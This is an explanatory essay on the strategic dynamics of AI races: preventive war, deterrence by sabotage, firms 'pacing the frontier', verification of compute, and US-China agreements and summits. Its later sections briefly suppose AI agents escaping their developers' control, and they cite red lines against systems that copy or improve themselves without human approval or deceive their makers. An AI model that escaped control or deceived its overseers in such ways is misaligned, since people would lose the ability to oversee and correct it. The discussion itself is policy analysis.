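Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when war destroys part of what they are fighting over and a bargain could leave both better off. One answer is that states bluff about their strength, so they can't agree on who would win. Another is that they may be unable to trust each other to keep the bargain. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that several kinds of this commitment problem share one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power.

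In a simple example, two states dispute a territory that is worth 1 this year and 1 next year. If they fight now, the winner keeps the territory for both years, but a war in either year destroys a fifth of the territory's value. One state has an 80 percent chance of winning now but will have only a 10 percent chance next year, because its rival is growing stronger. Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.28 to the declining state. To keep the peace, the rival could let it have everything this year, which is worth 1. Next year the declining state could expect only 0.1 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.08 from a war, so the rival would have no reason to offer it more than that. The declining state attacks because peace is worth at most 1.08 to it.

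If the rival handed over everything this year and 0.4 next year, each state would get more than it could expect from war. The rival would promise this, but once it was strong it would have no reason to hand over the 0.4.

If the decline were slower, and the state still had a 60 percent chance of winning next year, it could expect 0.48 then and would keep the peace. But *Commitment and conflict*, a dissertation, finds conditions under which slow shifts can also cause preventive war.

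Better information doesn't solve a commitment problem. In Powell's example, British officials before the Second World War were at first unsure how much Hitler wanted, and they made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, they became more certain that no concession they could accept would be enough, and war became more likely as their certainty grew.

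### Deterrence by sabotage

AI could create an unusually severe commitment problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might become so dominant that no coalition could punish it for breaking its promises. The essay puts the chance of this at over 50 percent if one state develops superintelligence alone, though this is a personal estimate. On this account, the laggard finds its rival's success intolerable because it has no guarantee of how the rival would behave afterwards. If the leader could bind itself to share the benefits, the laggard would much prefer that to a war.

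Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make essentially the same argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect states to deter one another from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage any AI project that comes close to achieving it. The sabotage could be a cyberattack or, at the extreme, the bombing of data centres. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

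Such a threat works only if the laggard can see that a rival's project is close to success and can stop it. The leader must also believe that the laggard would attack, but that it would not do so if the leader held back, since otherwise the leader gains nothing by holding back.

Each of these conditions is doubtful. Satellites can show how big a data centre is but not which algorithms it runs, so a laggard could miss a real breakthrough or attack over one that never happened. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, say it is unclear whether cyberattacks could disable a rival's programme. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States bombing the other's data centres, since both have nuclear weapons and the activity inside would look harmless. Officials may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is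 too late to act, which would make preventive war less likely but also make the threat of it less believable.

Rendall and colleagues cite replies to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney reach the conclusion given in the title. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute instead looked for changes that would let the proposal meet the conditions for deterrence.

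A state that is behind in AI might attack in desperation even if its rivals had doubted its threat to do so and had not been deterred. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might do so again if it saw a rival's AI improving itself very quickly.

The argument also assumes that superintelligence would overturn the balance of power. Fearon himself doubts this. According to Rendall and colleagues, he has argued that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligent opponent. If he is right, a nuclear-armed state that loses the race could still defend itself and would have less need to trust the winner. That would reassure China and the United States, but not states without nuclear weapons, such as Indonesia.

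### Why the two theories disagree about leads

In the race model, a laggard facing a growing gap can only take more risks or accept defeat, not bomb or sabotage the leader. The model also treats enmity as fixed, but the commitment problem is a reason to expect enmity to rise with the lead. Losing to a slightly stronger rival is tolerable, but if the rival would be strong enough to do as it liked afterwards, defeat may be almost as bad as a disaster.

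Rising enmity can cancel the safety benefit of a larger lead. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Doubling the gap to 0.4 lowers it to 20 percent if enmity stays the same. But if the larger gap frightens the laggard so much that enmity rises to 1, the winner's safety is 0.4/1 = 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent again. The laggard is also worse off than before because it now gets nothing even from a safe defeat, so it has very little to lose by attacking.

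American chip controls may both widen the US lead over China and increase enmity between the two countries. They are intended to widen the lead, and Beijing has called the latest of them economic coercion. Whether they make the race safer depends on whether the gap or the enmity grows faster, and no one has measured either well enough to tell. Reducing enmity without changing the gap is more likely to make the race safer, because it makes the leader more careful and gives the laggard less reason to attack.

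### What later models and an experiment found

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, studied firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. When more firms share the same total resources, they spend more of them on speed, and there is a higher risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives. This supports Armstrong and colleagues on the number of competitors, but it does not directly test the effect of a lead.

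When an industry has more than a certain number of firms, the firms keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. A firm that dropped out would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that threshold. In an industry with few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work.

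The two models differ on what happens if one firm slows down. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' newer model, a firm that can convincingly commit to moving more carefully leads its competitors to slow down too. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that takes more care than its lead allows loses. This is probably because Armstrong and colleagues give victory to whoever has the higher score, however small the difference, so a tiny cut in safety can decide the race. In the newer model, speed improves a firm's chances but doesn't guarantee that it wins. Real races are probably more like this, since nobody knows in advance which research will succeed. A leader may therefore have more room for caution than the formula Δ/e implies.

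Other papers have reached different conclusions about competition. Polborn's earlier solo paper (2025) found that the danger comes from having at least two competitors and that adding more makes them less reckless. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), firms rush to deploy AI when being first brings a large advantage, but they may also hold back to learn from a rival's mistakes, so a company that is behind may have a reason to wait. These results depend heavily on what each model assumes about the prize and who suffers from a failure, so a regulator could not safely conclude from any of them that fewer firms are better.

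Another kind of inequality, in how many connections developers have, has more encouraging effects. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates developers that choose between safe and unsafe work and tend to copy whoever does better. In the baseline, where every developer competes with every other, unsafe work spreads at some levels of risk even though everyone would be better off if all worked safely. If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, and the final prize is close and large, this happens when the chance of disaster is between 33 and 78 percent. Placing the developers on a grid, each with the same number of neighbours, hardly changes the result. Unsafe work becomes much less common when a few developers have many connections and most have few.

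The result suggests that a regulator could affect a whole industry by influencing a few well-connected firms. But the simulated firms differ in how many competitors they have, not in how capable they are, so a well-connected firm does not necessarily have a lead. A disaster in the simulations also harms only the developers who took the risk. That assumption may fit a faulty product, but it leaves out the catastrophes that worry Armstrong and colleagues.

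There is less evidence about how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put participants in pairs and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each later round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

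Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but found no difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also chose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead.

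The evidence that falling behind encourages risk-taking is suggestive at best. When both players had chosen safely in the previous round, being further ahead made an unsafe choice less likely. This effect was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113), and it did not hold for players who had just made an unsafe choice. The participants also played for small stakes and could not attack each other, so the experiment provides no evidence about preventive war.

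### The case for and against a clear leader

The best argument for having a clear leader is that it has more time. A company with a rival two weeks behind may have to release a model before it understands how the model behaves, whereas a company a year ahead has time to find out. Some people also care a great deal about who leads. *Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner as writing that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage and that the survival of the free world would be at stake. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes him calling an international treaty on safety "fanciful". If he is right about treaties, a lead for the more trustworthy side may be the best protection available.

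But somebody has to win that lead first. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams get ahead by luck, because each team's capability is fixed before the race starts. Real companies and states get ahead by racing, which may use up the time the lead was supposed to provide. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States might lose such a race, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI it builds. They don't think China is yet determined to reach superintelligence first, so an American push to do so could create the competition its supporters fear. A lead also may not last, since a rival can steal the leader's work.

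A real company with a lead might also use the time to build an even better model or win more customers instead of improving safety. The race model excludes this because the race ends when somebody wins, so a lead is only useful for taking more precautions. Later models let rivals make more than one decision. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), for example, rivals watch each other over time, and a leader can race ahead to a chosen distance and then pause until safety work or its rival catches up.

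Competition is only one reason companies take risks. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into impatience, the harm a disaster does to others, and competition itself. A clear lead relieves the competitive pressure, but a company with no rivals could still move too fast if it was impatient or if other people would bear most of the harm from its mistakes.

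Armstrong and colleagues' model assigns payoffs only to the teams in the race, not to anyone else their AI affects. It treats a victory as complete if the AI causes no disaster, whatever the winner does with it afterwards. A clear leader could win safely and then charge hospitals whatever it liked, and the chance of disaster in the model would still be zero.

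## What changes when rivals can see each other's capabilities

A developer with a lead could pause until safety research catches up, but it has little reason to do so if a rival may be building something better in secret. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to "pace the frontier", or slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh recount this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and work out when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. The answer depends a lot on how soon each firm can see what the other has built.

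### Racing and pacing

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the total of its past progress, and the frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Disaster can strike only while the frontier is above the threshold. The hazard (the chance of disaster per unit of time) is then either constant or increases with the gap between the two. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

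Until then, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at the rate exp(αA − βB). Its profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, but α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when they advance together.

Under racing, both firms develop at full speed whatever happens. Under pacing, a firm that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up, while the leader stops at a chosen distance above the threshold. Once the firms are level, they advance together along the threshold at speed g, or pause if they are a little above it.

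An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither firm could improve on by changing its own. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ, there are three cases:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing is not.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

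Suppose time is measured in years, g is 0.5, α is 0.3 and β is 0.2. Profits grow at α − β, or 10 percent a year, if both firms race, and at half that rate if both pace. Racing adds 5 percentage points of growth but exposes the firms to the hazard, so both firms do at least as well by pacing when the hazard is at least 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 a year. The upper cutoff is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

The figure of 0.05 compares two outcomes in which the firms behave alike, but neither firm can choose for both. Let the hazard be 0.1 a year, and let firms discount future profits at 20 percent a year. If the firms start level at the threshold and each picks one speed for ever, a firm's future profits are worth the following multiples of its current annual profit:

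| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm paces | 6.7 | 2.9 |
| Firm races | 10 | 5 |

Each firm does better by racing, whether its rival races or paces, but both prefer pacing together to racing together. Pacing can be an equilibrium only because the firms see each other's progress and can respond. If one firm starts racing, its rival immediately does the same, so the first firm gets 5 instead of the 10 it would get if its rival kept pacing. Each firm therefore prefers to keep pacing, which gives it 6.7.

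When capabilities are visible, a hazard of 0.05 is enough to make pacing an equilibrium, but it doesn't ensure that the firms will pace. At hazards up to 0.15, a firm that expects its rival to race regardless does better by racing too. Two firms could both prefer pacing, know this about each other, and still race because neither expects the other to hold back.

The firms' starting point also matters. Two level firms already above the threshold would have to wait through a dangerous period before safety caught up. In this example, they would wait up to about 2.3 years, but would rather keep racing if safety needed longer. An industry that leaves pacing too late may therefore lose the incentive to do it. With faster safety research (g = 0.8), the cutoffs would fall to 0.02 and 0.06, and racing would no longer be an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.1.

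Nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* puts the chance at 75 percent if three laboratories race and 5.8 percent if they follow a common rule. But the 75 percent is an assumption taken from forecasters. If the chance under racing is 25 percent instead, the rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, so the benefit shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of only 5 to 10 percent. Two firms that disagreed this much about the danger might also disagree about whether pacing was worthwhile.

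### Models that rivals cannot see

Developers use or test models internally before the public hears of them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag, L, between building a model and deploying it. The rival learns of the model only when it is deployed. A firm can therefore develop at full speed for a period L while its rival still believes that both are pacing. This gives the firm a lead of (1 − g)L, which the rival can't undo by racing afterwards.

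The lag matters only between the two cutoffs, where the firms pace only if it is short enough. Below the lower cutoff they would not pace whatever the lag, and above the upper one each would pace even if its rival never responded. With the numbers above, the longest lag that still allows pacing is about four years at a hazard of 0.1 but only about eight months at 0.06. The parameters are invented, so these lags are no guide to real firms, but secrecy clearly does the most damage when the firms gain little from pacing.

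The model assumes that an undeployed system earns nothing and endangers nobody, which is doubtful. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published a report in May 2026 on the risks from AI agents that companies run internally. An internal system that speeds up its developer's research would widen a hidden lead faster, making cheating more tempting. It could also cause a disaster before release, which would make cheating riskier for the cheat. The model doesn't show which effect would be larger.

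In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms can stop but not start again. When risk is high, each wants to stop only if the other does. If they cannot monitor each other well, they enter a war of attrition, each continuing in the hope that the other will give up first. Slowing down is less of a gamble in the newer model because a firm that finds that its rival has cheated can speed up again.

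Firms could shorten the lag by showing each other what their unreleased models can do, either directly or through an evaluator stationed inside the company.

### When information makes a race more dangerous

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, two hostile teams could be more dangerous when they knew each other's capabilities. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that whether this knowledge increases the danger depends on how much luck can affect who wins.

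They keep the same trade-off between safety and speed, but the state with the higher score no longer wins for certain. If the two states' scores are k₁ and k₂, state 1 wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

The number m measures how strongly a lead determines who wins the race. A state that leads by 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6, and 99 percent if m is 50. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the case in which m is infinite.

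When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but cut safety to get ahead if they are close. The second effect can outweigh the first in a very decisive race, but in a less decisive one even close rivals gain little by cutting safety. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until decisiveness (m) reaches about 6, and more dangerous beyond that.

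The Cold War illustrates how accurate information about a rival's capabilities could either calm a race or intensify it. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and America built missiles quickly to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have calmed that race. The launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 intensified another one. It publicly proved that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to an American satellite programme that he had allowed to drift. Both races had many other causes, so these cases show how information could affect a race but don't test whether it does.

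The two models seem to disagree about openness mainly because the actors use the information differently. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states learn their positions and then choose a level of safety once. They can use the information to judge whether reducing safety could win the race, but not to respond to cheating, because they have no further moves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms watch each other throughout and nobody ever wins outright, so a firm can use what it sees to punish a rival that speeds up. A single announcement that two hostile states are nearly level could therefore lead them to race at the expense of safety, whereas continuous monitoring could help two firms that are already holding back to keep doing so.

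AI developers currently release one model after another, and rivals often catch up within months, which suggests that no single lead is decisive. But a government that expects the first superintelligence to settle the contest will still treat the race as decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that this belief grows as progress becomes easier to predict. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American government could forecast how long the work would take, and it spent far more money on speeding it up. If AI follows the same course, rivals would do well to set up monitoring early, before news about the other side becomes a reason to hurry.

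Another result is that a race becomes more dangerous if the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster, because each side bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival. This assumption may fit AI better than the assumption that only the leading model matters, since a developer in second place could also release something harmful.

### Why states refuse inspections

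*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the contest for superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", in which states would rather all hold back than all race, and will race only if they think others will. If so, a way of verifying restraint could be enough to prevent the race, and rivals should be keen to agree on monitoring.

An inspector learns more than whether a state is keeping its promise. An agreement needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side would rather use what it has learned to attack or to arm itself. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) calls this the transparency–security trade-off. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than a state can safely allow, no agreement will work, even though both sides would be better off with one. In the paper's model, if monitoring revealed only whether a state was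 complying, the two sides could always find an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

Iraq between 1990 and 2003 is one case in which arms control failed. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it still obstructed inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office. That office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam, so inspectors couldn't investigate the programmes without also learning about his security. This put him at risk because the United States was trying to have him overthrown and the CIA had already penetrated inspection teams. American officials took Iraq's resistance as evidence that it had weapons to hide, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

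Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq could have proved it had disarmed, and there would have been no war. They may be too confident, since a government that wanted to remove Saddam might have found another reason to do so. But they explain convincingly why an innocent party may refuse inspection.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows how two enemies could verify an agreement while limiting what inspections revealed. Satellites could count missiles in fixed silos, but the missiles banned by this treaty were on mobile launchers, so the two sides needed inspections. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. In the second round of talks, it proposed intrusive inspections at only one production site, with a sensor that could detect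 whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership also came to think that its generals had exaggerated the danger of inspections. Both sides signed the treaty even though they understood that some cheating might go unnoticed.

A large AI data centre is easy to find and uses a great deal of power, but inspecting one could reveal more than whether a country is keeping an agreement. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that the same machines may run commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. To check whether a training run had stayed under an agreed limit, an inspector might ask how many chips the site had, how they were connected and how busy they were. The answers would also show how quickly the country could mobilise its compute and where its bottlenecks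 were.

Daley disagrees with Katzke and Futerman here. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. Verification has usually worked under those conditions. Daley's description fits today's industry better, because developers train their most advanced models to sell them to ordinary customers. A government could set up a separate project, but until one does, inspectors would have to examine the same companies that banks and hospitals rely on.

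Better technology doesn't necessarily make the trade-off easier. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) makes this point about small satellites and AI, which can help a state both verify an agreement and gather military secrets. Daley describes a possible vicious circle. A state that fears what a rival's AI could infer from its records hands over fewer of them. The rival becomes less sure that the state is complying, and critics within the rival state demand stricter checks. Those checks would expose more, so the first state resists them harder.

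### What verification can show so far

Chips are the obvious thing for rivals to track first, because a few companies make them and a large training run needs thousands. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes agreements with a compute threshold, an amount of processing capacity above which a violation becomes possible. Someone would have to account for all compute above that threshold. A reliable register of chips would show who has enough to break the rules, but not how they are using them. Smugglers have already hidden some chips, so the register would start out incomplete. The paper does not cover consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors, and it leaves open whether someone could use those to break an agreement.

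Some of these checks are already in use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes remote video inspection, in which an official looks over a data centre by video link, as a relatively established way to confirm that exported chips are where the buyer said they would be. Nobody yet audits for this purpose how much compute cloud companies provide to each customer, though existing technology would allow it. The paper suggests that export controls could serve as a test of the methods a future treaty would need.

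Checks under export controls would test the verification equipment better than they would test the politics of a treaty with China. Under export controls, the United States checks buyers who will lose their supply if they refuse, but a treaty would also require American companies to let China check them.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The strictest form of auditing, which combines short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible. The larger obstacle is consent. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency mostly inspects regional powers and that great powers have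 not accepted anything as invasive, though the 1987 treaty shows that they will accept narrower inspections. Cyber weapons are a harder case, since they lose most of their value once a rival knows what they are, and the same model may both write software and attack it.

Researchers are also working on checks that would protect the operator's secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes placing a device on the cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. The device would record hashes of all the traffic, which are short codes that change if the data changes but don't reveal the data. The operator would declare what work its machines had done, and might later have to show that this work matched the recorded codes. This could satisfy a rival that the site had done no undeclared work. Someone would still need to check that the declared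 work was allowed, and the method could not reveal an undeclared data centre.

Daley reports that researchers have measured and reduced the leakage of secrets in six limited verification tasks, but he calls it conjecture that a whole monitoring system could keep its secrets from a hostile state. The trade-off will remain severe until someone shows that one can.

All these methods measure compute, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model observe each other's capability. Compute is an imperfect guide to capability, because a better algorithm gets more from the same chips and a finished model can gain new abilities if its users let it spend longer on each answer. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, therefore looks at how inspectors could verify limits on research itself. He lists 28 possible methods, including whistleblowers, search warrants, reviews of training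 code and ordinary espionage, and says that some are not ready to use and others may prove undesirable. Several also depend on the country. An engineer who reports her employer can turn to a free press and independent courts in California but has much less protection in Shenzhen.

The speed of detection also matters. Monitors who discover a forbidden training run after the developer has finished and copied the model can tell other states what happened, but they can't prevent it.

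### The 2026 calls to pace the frontier

In July 2026, two months before Amodei's essay, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter about pacing. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the signatories urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need. The request was sensible because the most important tools do not exist yet.

The leaders' public support for pacing is harder to interpret. When both racing and pacing are possible equilibria, the outcome depends on what firms expect of each other, so a public statement could help bring about pacing. But a chief executive who intended to keep racing would also like his rivals to slow down, and could sign the same statement without giving anything up. A company would provide much better evidence by letting its rivals, or an outsider they trusted, see what its unreleased models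 could do. That would be hard to fake, and it would shorten the lag that makes cheating attractive.

American developers could probably start among themselves. They are under one government, and their secrets are mainly commercial, so an inspector from a trusted third party would threaten them less than a Chinese official would. But the model has only two firms. In reality there are more, and each additional one might break away. The model's firms also know exactly where the safety threshold is, while real developers do not, so a company that wanted to speed up could claim that its safety research was keeping pace. The developers would need to agree in advance on which test results would require everyone to pause.

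Pacing would also reduce the power asymmetry between rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader waits while the follower catches up, which closes the capability gap between them. A leader might therefore refuse to wait. American export controls are meant to keep China behind, and the United States could hardly pursue that aim while waiting for Chinese developers to catch up. Daley expects monitoring to appeal to both powers only if neither believes that a temporary lead could become permanent.

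Critics such as the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Horowitz has an interest in the matter because his firm invests in AI start-ups, but the model gives the worry some support. Its two firms keep earning growing profits while they pace themselves, no newcomer enters, and the model leaves out their customers. A ministry in Jakarta would be less likely to suffer a disaster if the leading developers paced themselves, but it would have no say in where they set the threshold.

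## How rival and unequal states reach agreements on AI

For Chinese developers to join American ones in pacing AI development, the two governments would have to agree on at least part of the arrangement. That would be an ambitious first agreement for governments that distrust each other. Such governments usually start with a small promise that both want, and try for more if both keep it.

### From a shared fear to a first promise

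Suppose the United States and China worry that AI agents, models that act on their own by running code or using websites, could escape their developers' control. They share a fear to start from, since neither wants such an agent to shut down a power grid, whoever built it. They also need to agree on the facts, because a government that doesn't believe agents could escape won't give anything up to prevent it. They can then make a narrow promise, such as to warn each other when an agent escapes. To keep it, they need a channel with people on both sides who can send and receive warnings at any hour. Each side also needs a way to notice if the other breaks the promise, perhaps by comparing the warnings it receives with the break-ins its own engineers find.

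Governments don't always take these steps in order. Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up a channel before saying publicly what would justify using it.

Inequality hinders agreement most when the two sides are deciding what to promise. The United States has several times as much compute as China. If both promised to stop adding compute, they would preserve that ratio, so China would give up its chance to catch up. The United States would give up growth to restrain a rival it already leads. A promise to warn each other about accidents is much easier to make because it does not restrict their competition.

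James Fearon showed in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that states find it harder to agree on terms the longer a deal is likely to last. Promises are easier to enforce between states that expect to deal with each other for decades, because a state that cheats loses many years of cooperation. But the losses from slightly worse terms also add up over those years, so each side has more reason to hold out for better ones.

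Chinese commentators have openly voiced the weaker side's complaint. In November 2026 the leaders of the United States, China and Russia agreed to talk about reducing nuclear risks. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, objected that three-way negotiations would be neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal was so much smaller than the other two. It also quoted the trade scholar Cui Fan, who thought Washington wanted to manage AI's risks jointly with China while keeping its own technological advantage.

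### Scientists' dialogues

Scientists can look for shared fears and facts when their governments are barely speaking. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought Chinese and Western researchers together since 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including the Canadian Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao agreed on "red lines" for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or deceive its makers.

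No government signed the statement, and no developer had to change anything because of it. The people who attend such meetings tend to be worried about AI already, so their agreement is weak evidence of what a defence ministry would accept.

The best precedent is the Pugwash conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists began meeting in 1957. Historians credit the conferences with some of the groundwork for the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The treaty took years to reach, and it needed leaders who wanted it for their own reasons.

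### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have held four main AI summits since 2023, and these have produced voluntary declarations and company pledges but no binding rules.

| Summit | What participants agreed | Who stayed out | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, with both the United States and China, recognised that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm | Russia; China took no part in the second day's understanding on testing models | Britain and the United States set up public institutes to test models |
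| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies, one of them Chinese, promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks | China did not sign the ministers' statement | Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China, endorsed "inclusive and sustainable" AI | The United States and Britain | Little that anyone has traced to the declaration |
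| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration on spreading AI's benefits | Few major AI powers | Too early to tell |

The Seoul pledge had the clearest effect because anyone could check whether a company had published a framework. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the summit, so Seoul probably spread an existing practice to other firms more than it created one. Britain had likewise started assembling its team of testers months before the Bletchley summit, though the summit gave ministers a deadline and an audience.

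Support for the declarations grew as they dealt less with catastrophe. Bletchley brought the rivals together around a specific fear of catastrophe. The New Delhi declaration had three times as many signatories, but it was mostly about access to AI and its use in development. Access matters a great deal to countries like Kenya, and the large turnout gave them more of a hearing but no say over what American or Chinese developers build.

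### The safety report and the UN bodies

The Bletchley participants also commissioned a scientific assessment of the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Bengio chairs it, and it has grown into the International AI Safety Report, whose second full edition came out in February 2026. More than a hundred experts contributed, and some thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated advisers. The report makes no policy recommendations, so governments that want different policies can more easily accept the same facts.

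The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second. An American negotiator can now more easily say that his government never accepted the second edition's findings, although they are no less accurate without US backing. Such a report can also go out of date within months, and rivals can always dispute an account of dangers that have not happened yet.

The UN General Assembly created two further bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, and no more than two can share a nationality or an employer. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for all member states. Its first meetings are planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Through these bodies, the hundred or more countries that belong to none of the leading AI initiatives can take part in AI governance without an invitation from a richer state.

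In 2024 the United States and China each co-sponsored the other's General Assembly resolution on AI. But in February 2026, when the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American adviser Michael Kratsios had already told the Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

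The panel summarises research on civilian uses of AI. It has no power to control anyone, and it can't take up the military questions that worry Washington and Beijing most. China's position is more favourable. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the UN should have the central role in AI governance. China stands to gain from this, since it has many friends in the General Assembly and would be the junior party in a deal between the two powers alone.

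### Nuclear weapons and the 2024 statement

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva the following May. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about export controls. The two governments did not hold a second round while Biden was in office.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published this in nearly the same words. The commitment required little of them, as neither had proposed letting a machine launch missiles, and they set up no way to verify compliance.

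It also left a difficult case unresolved. Suppose an AI system tells an officer that missiles are incoming and that he has ten minutes to respond. He still makes the decision, but if he cannot check the warning, the system's output largely determines what he decides.

Both countries have been reluctant to go further in larger groups. In February 2026, neither joined the 35 countries that endorsed principles for military AI at a conference in Spain.

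### The dialogue and the incident channel

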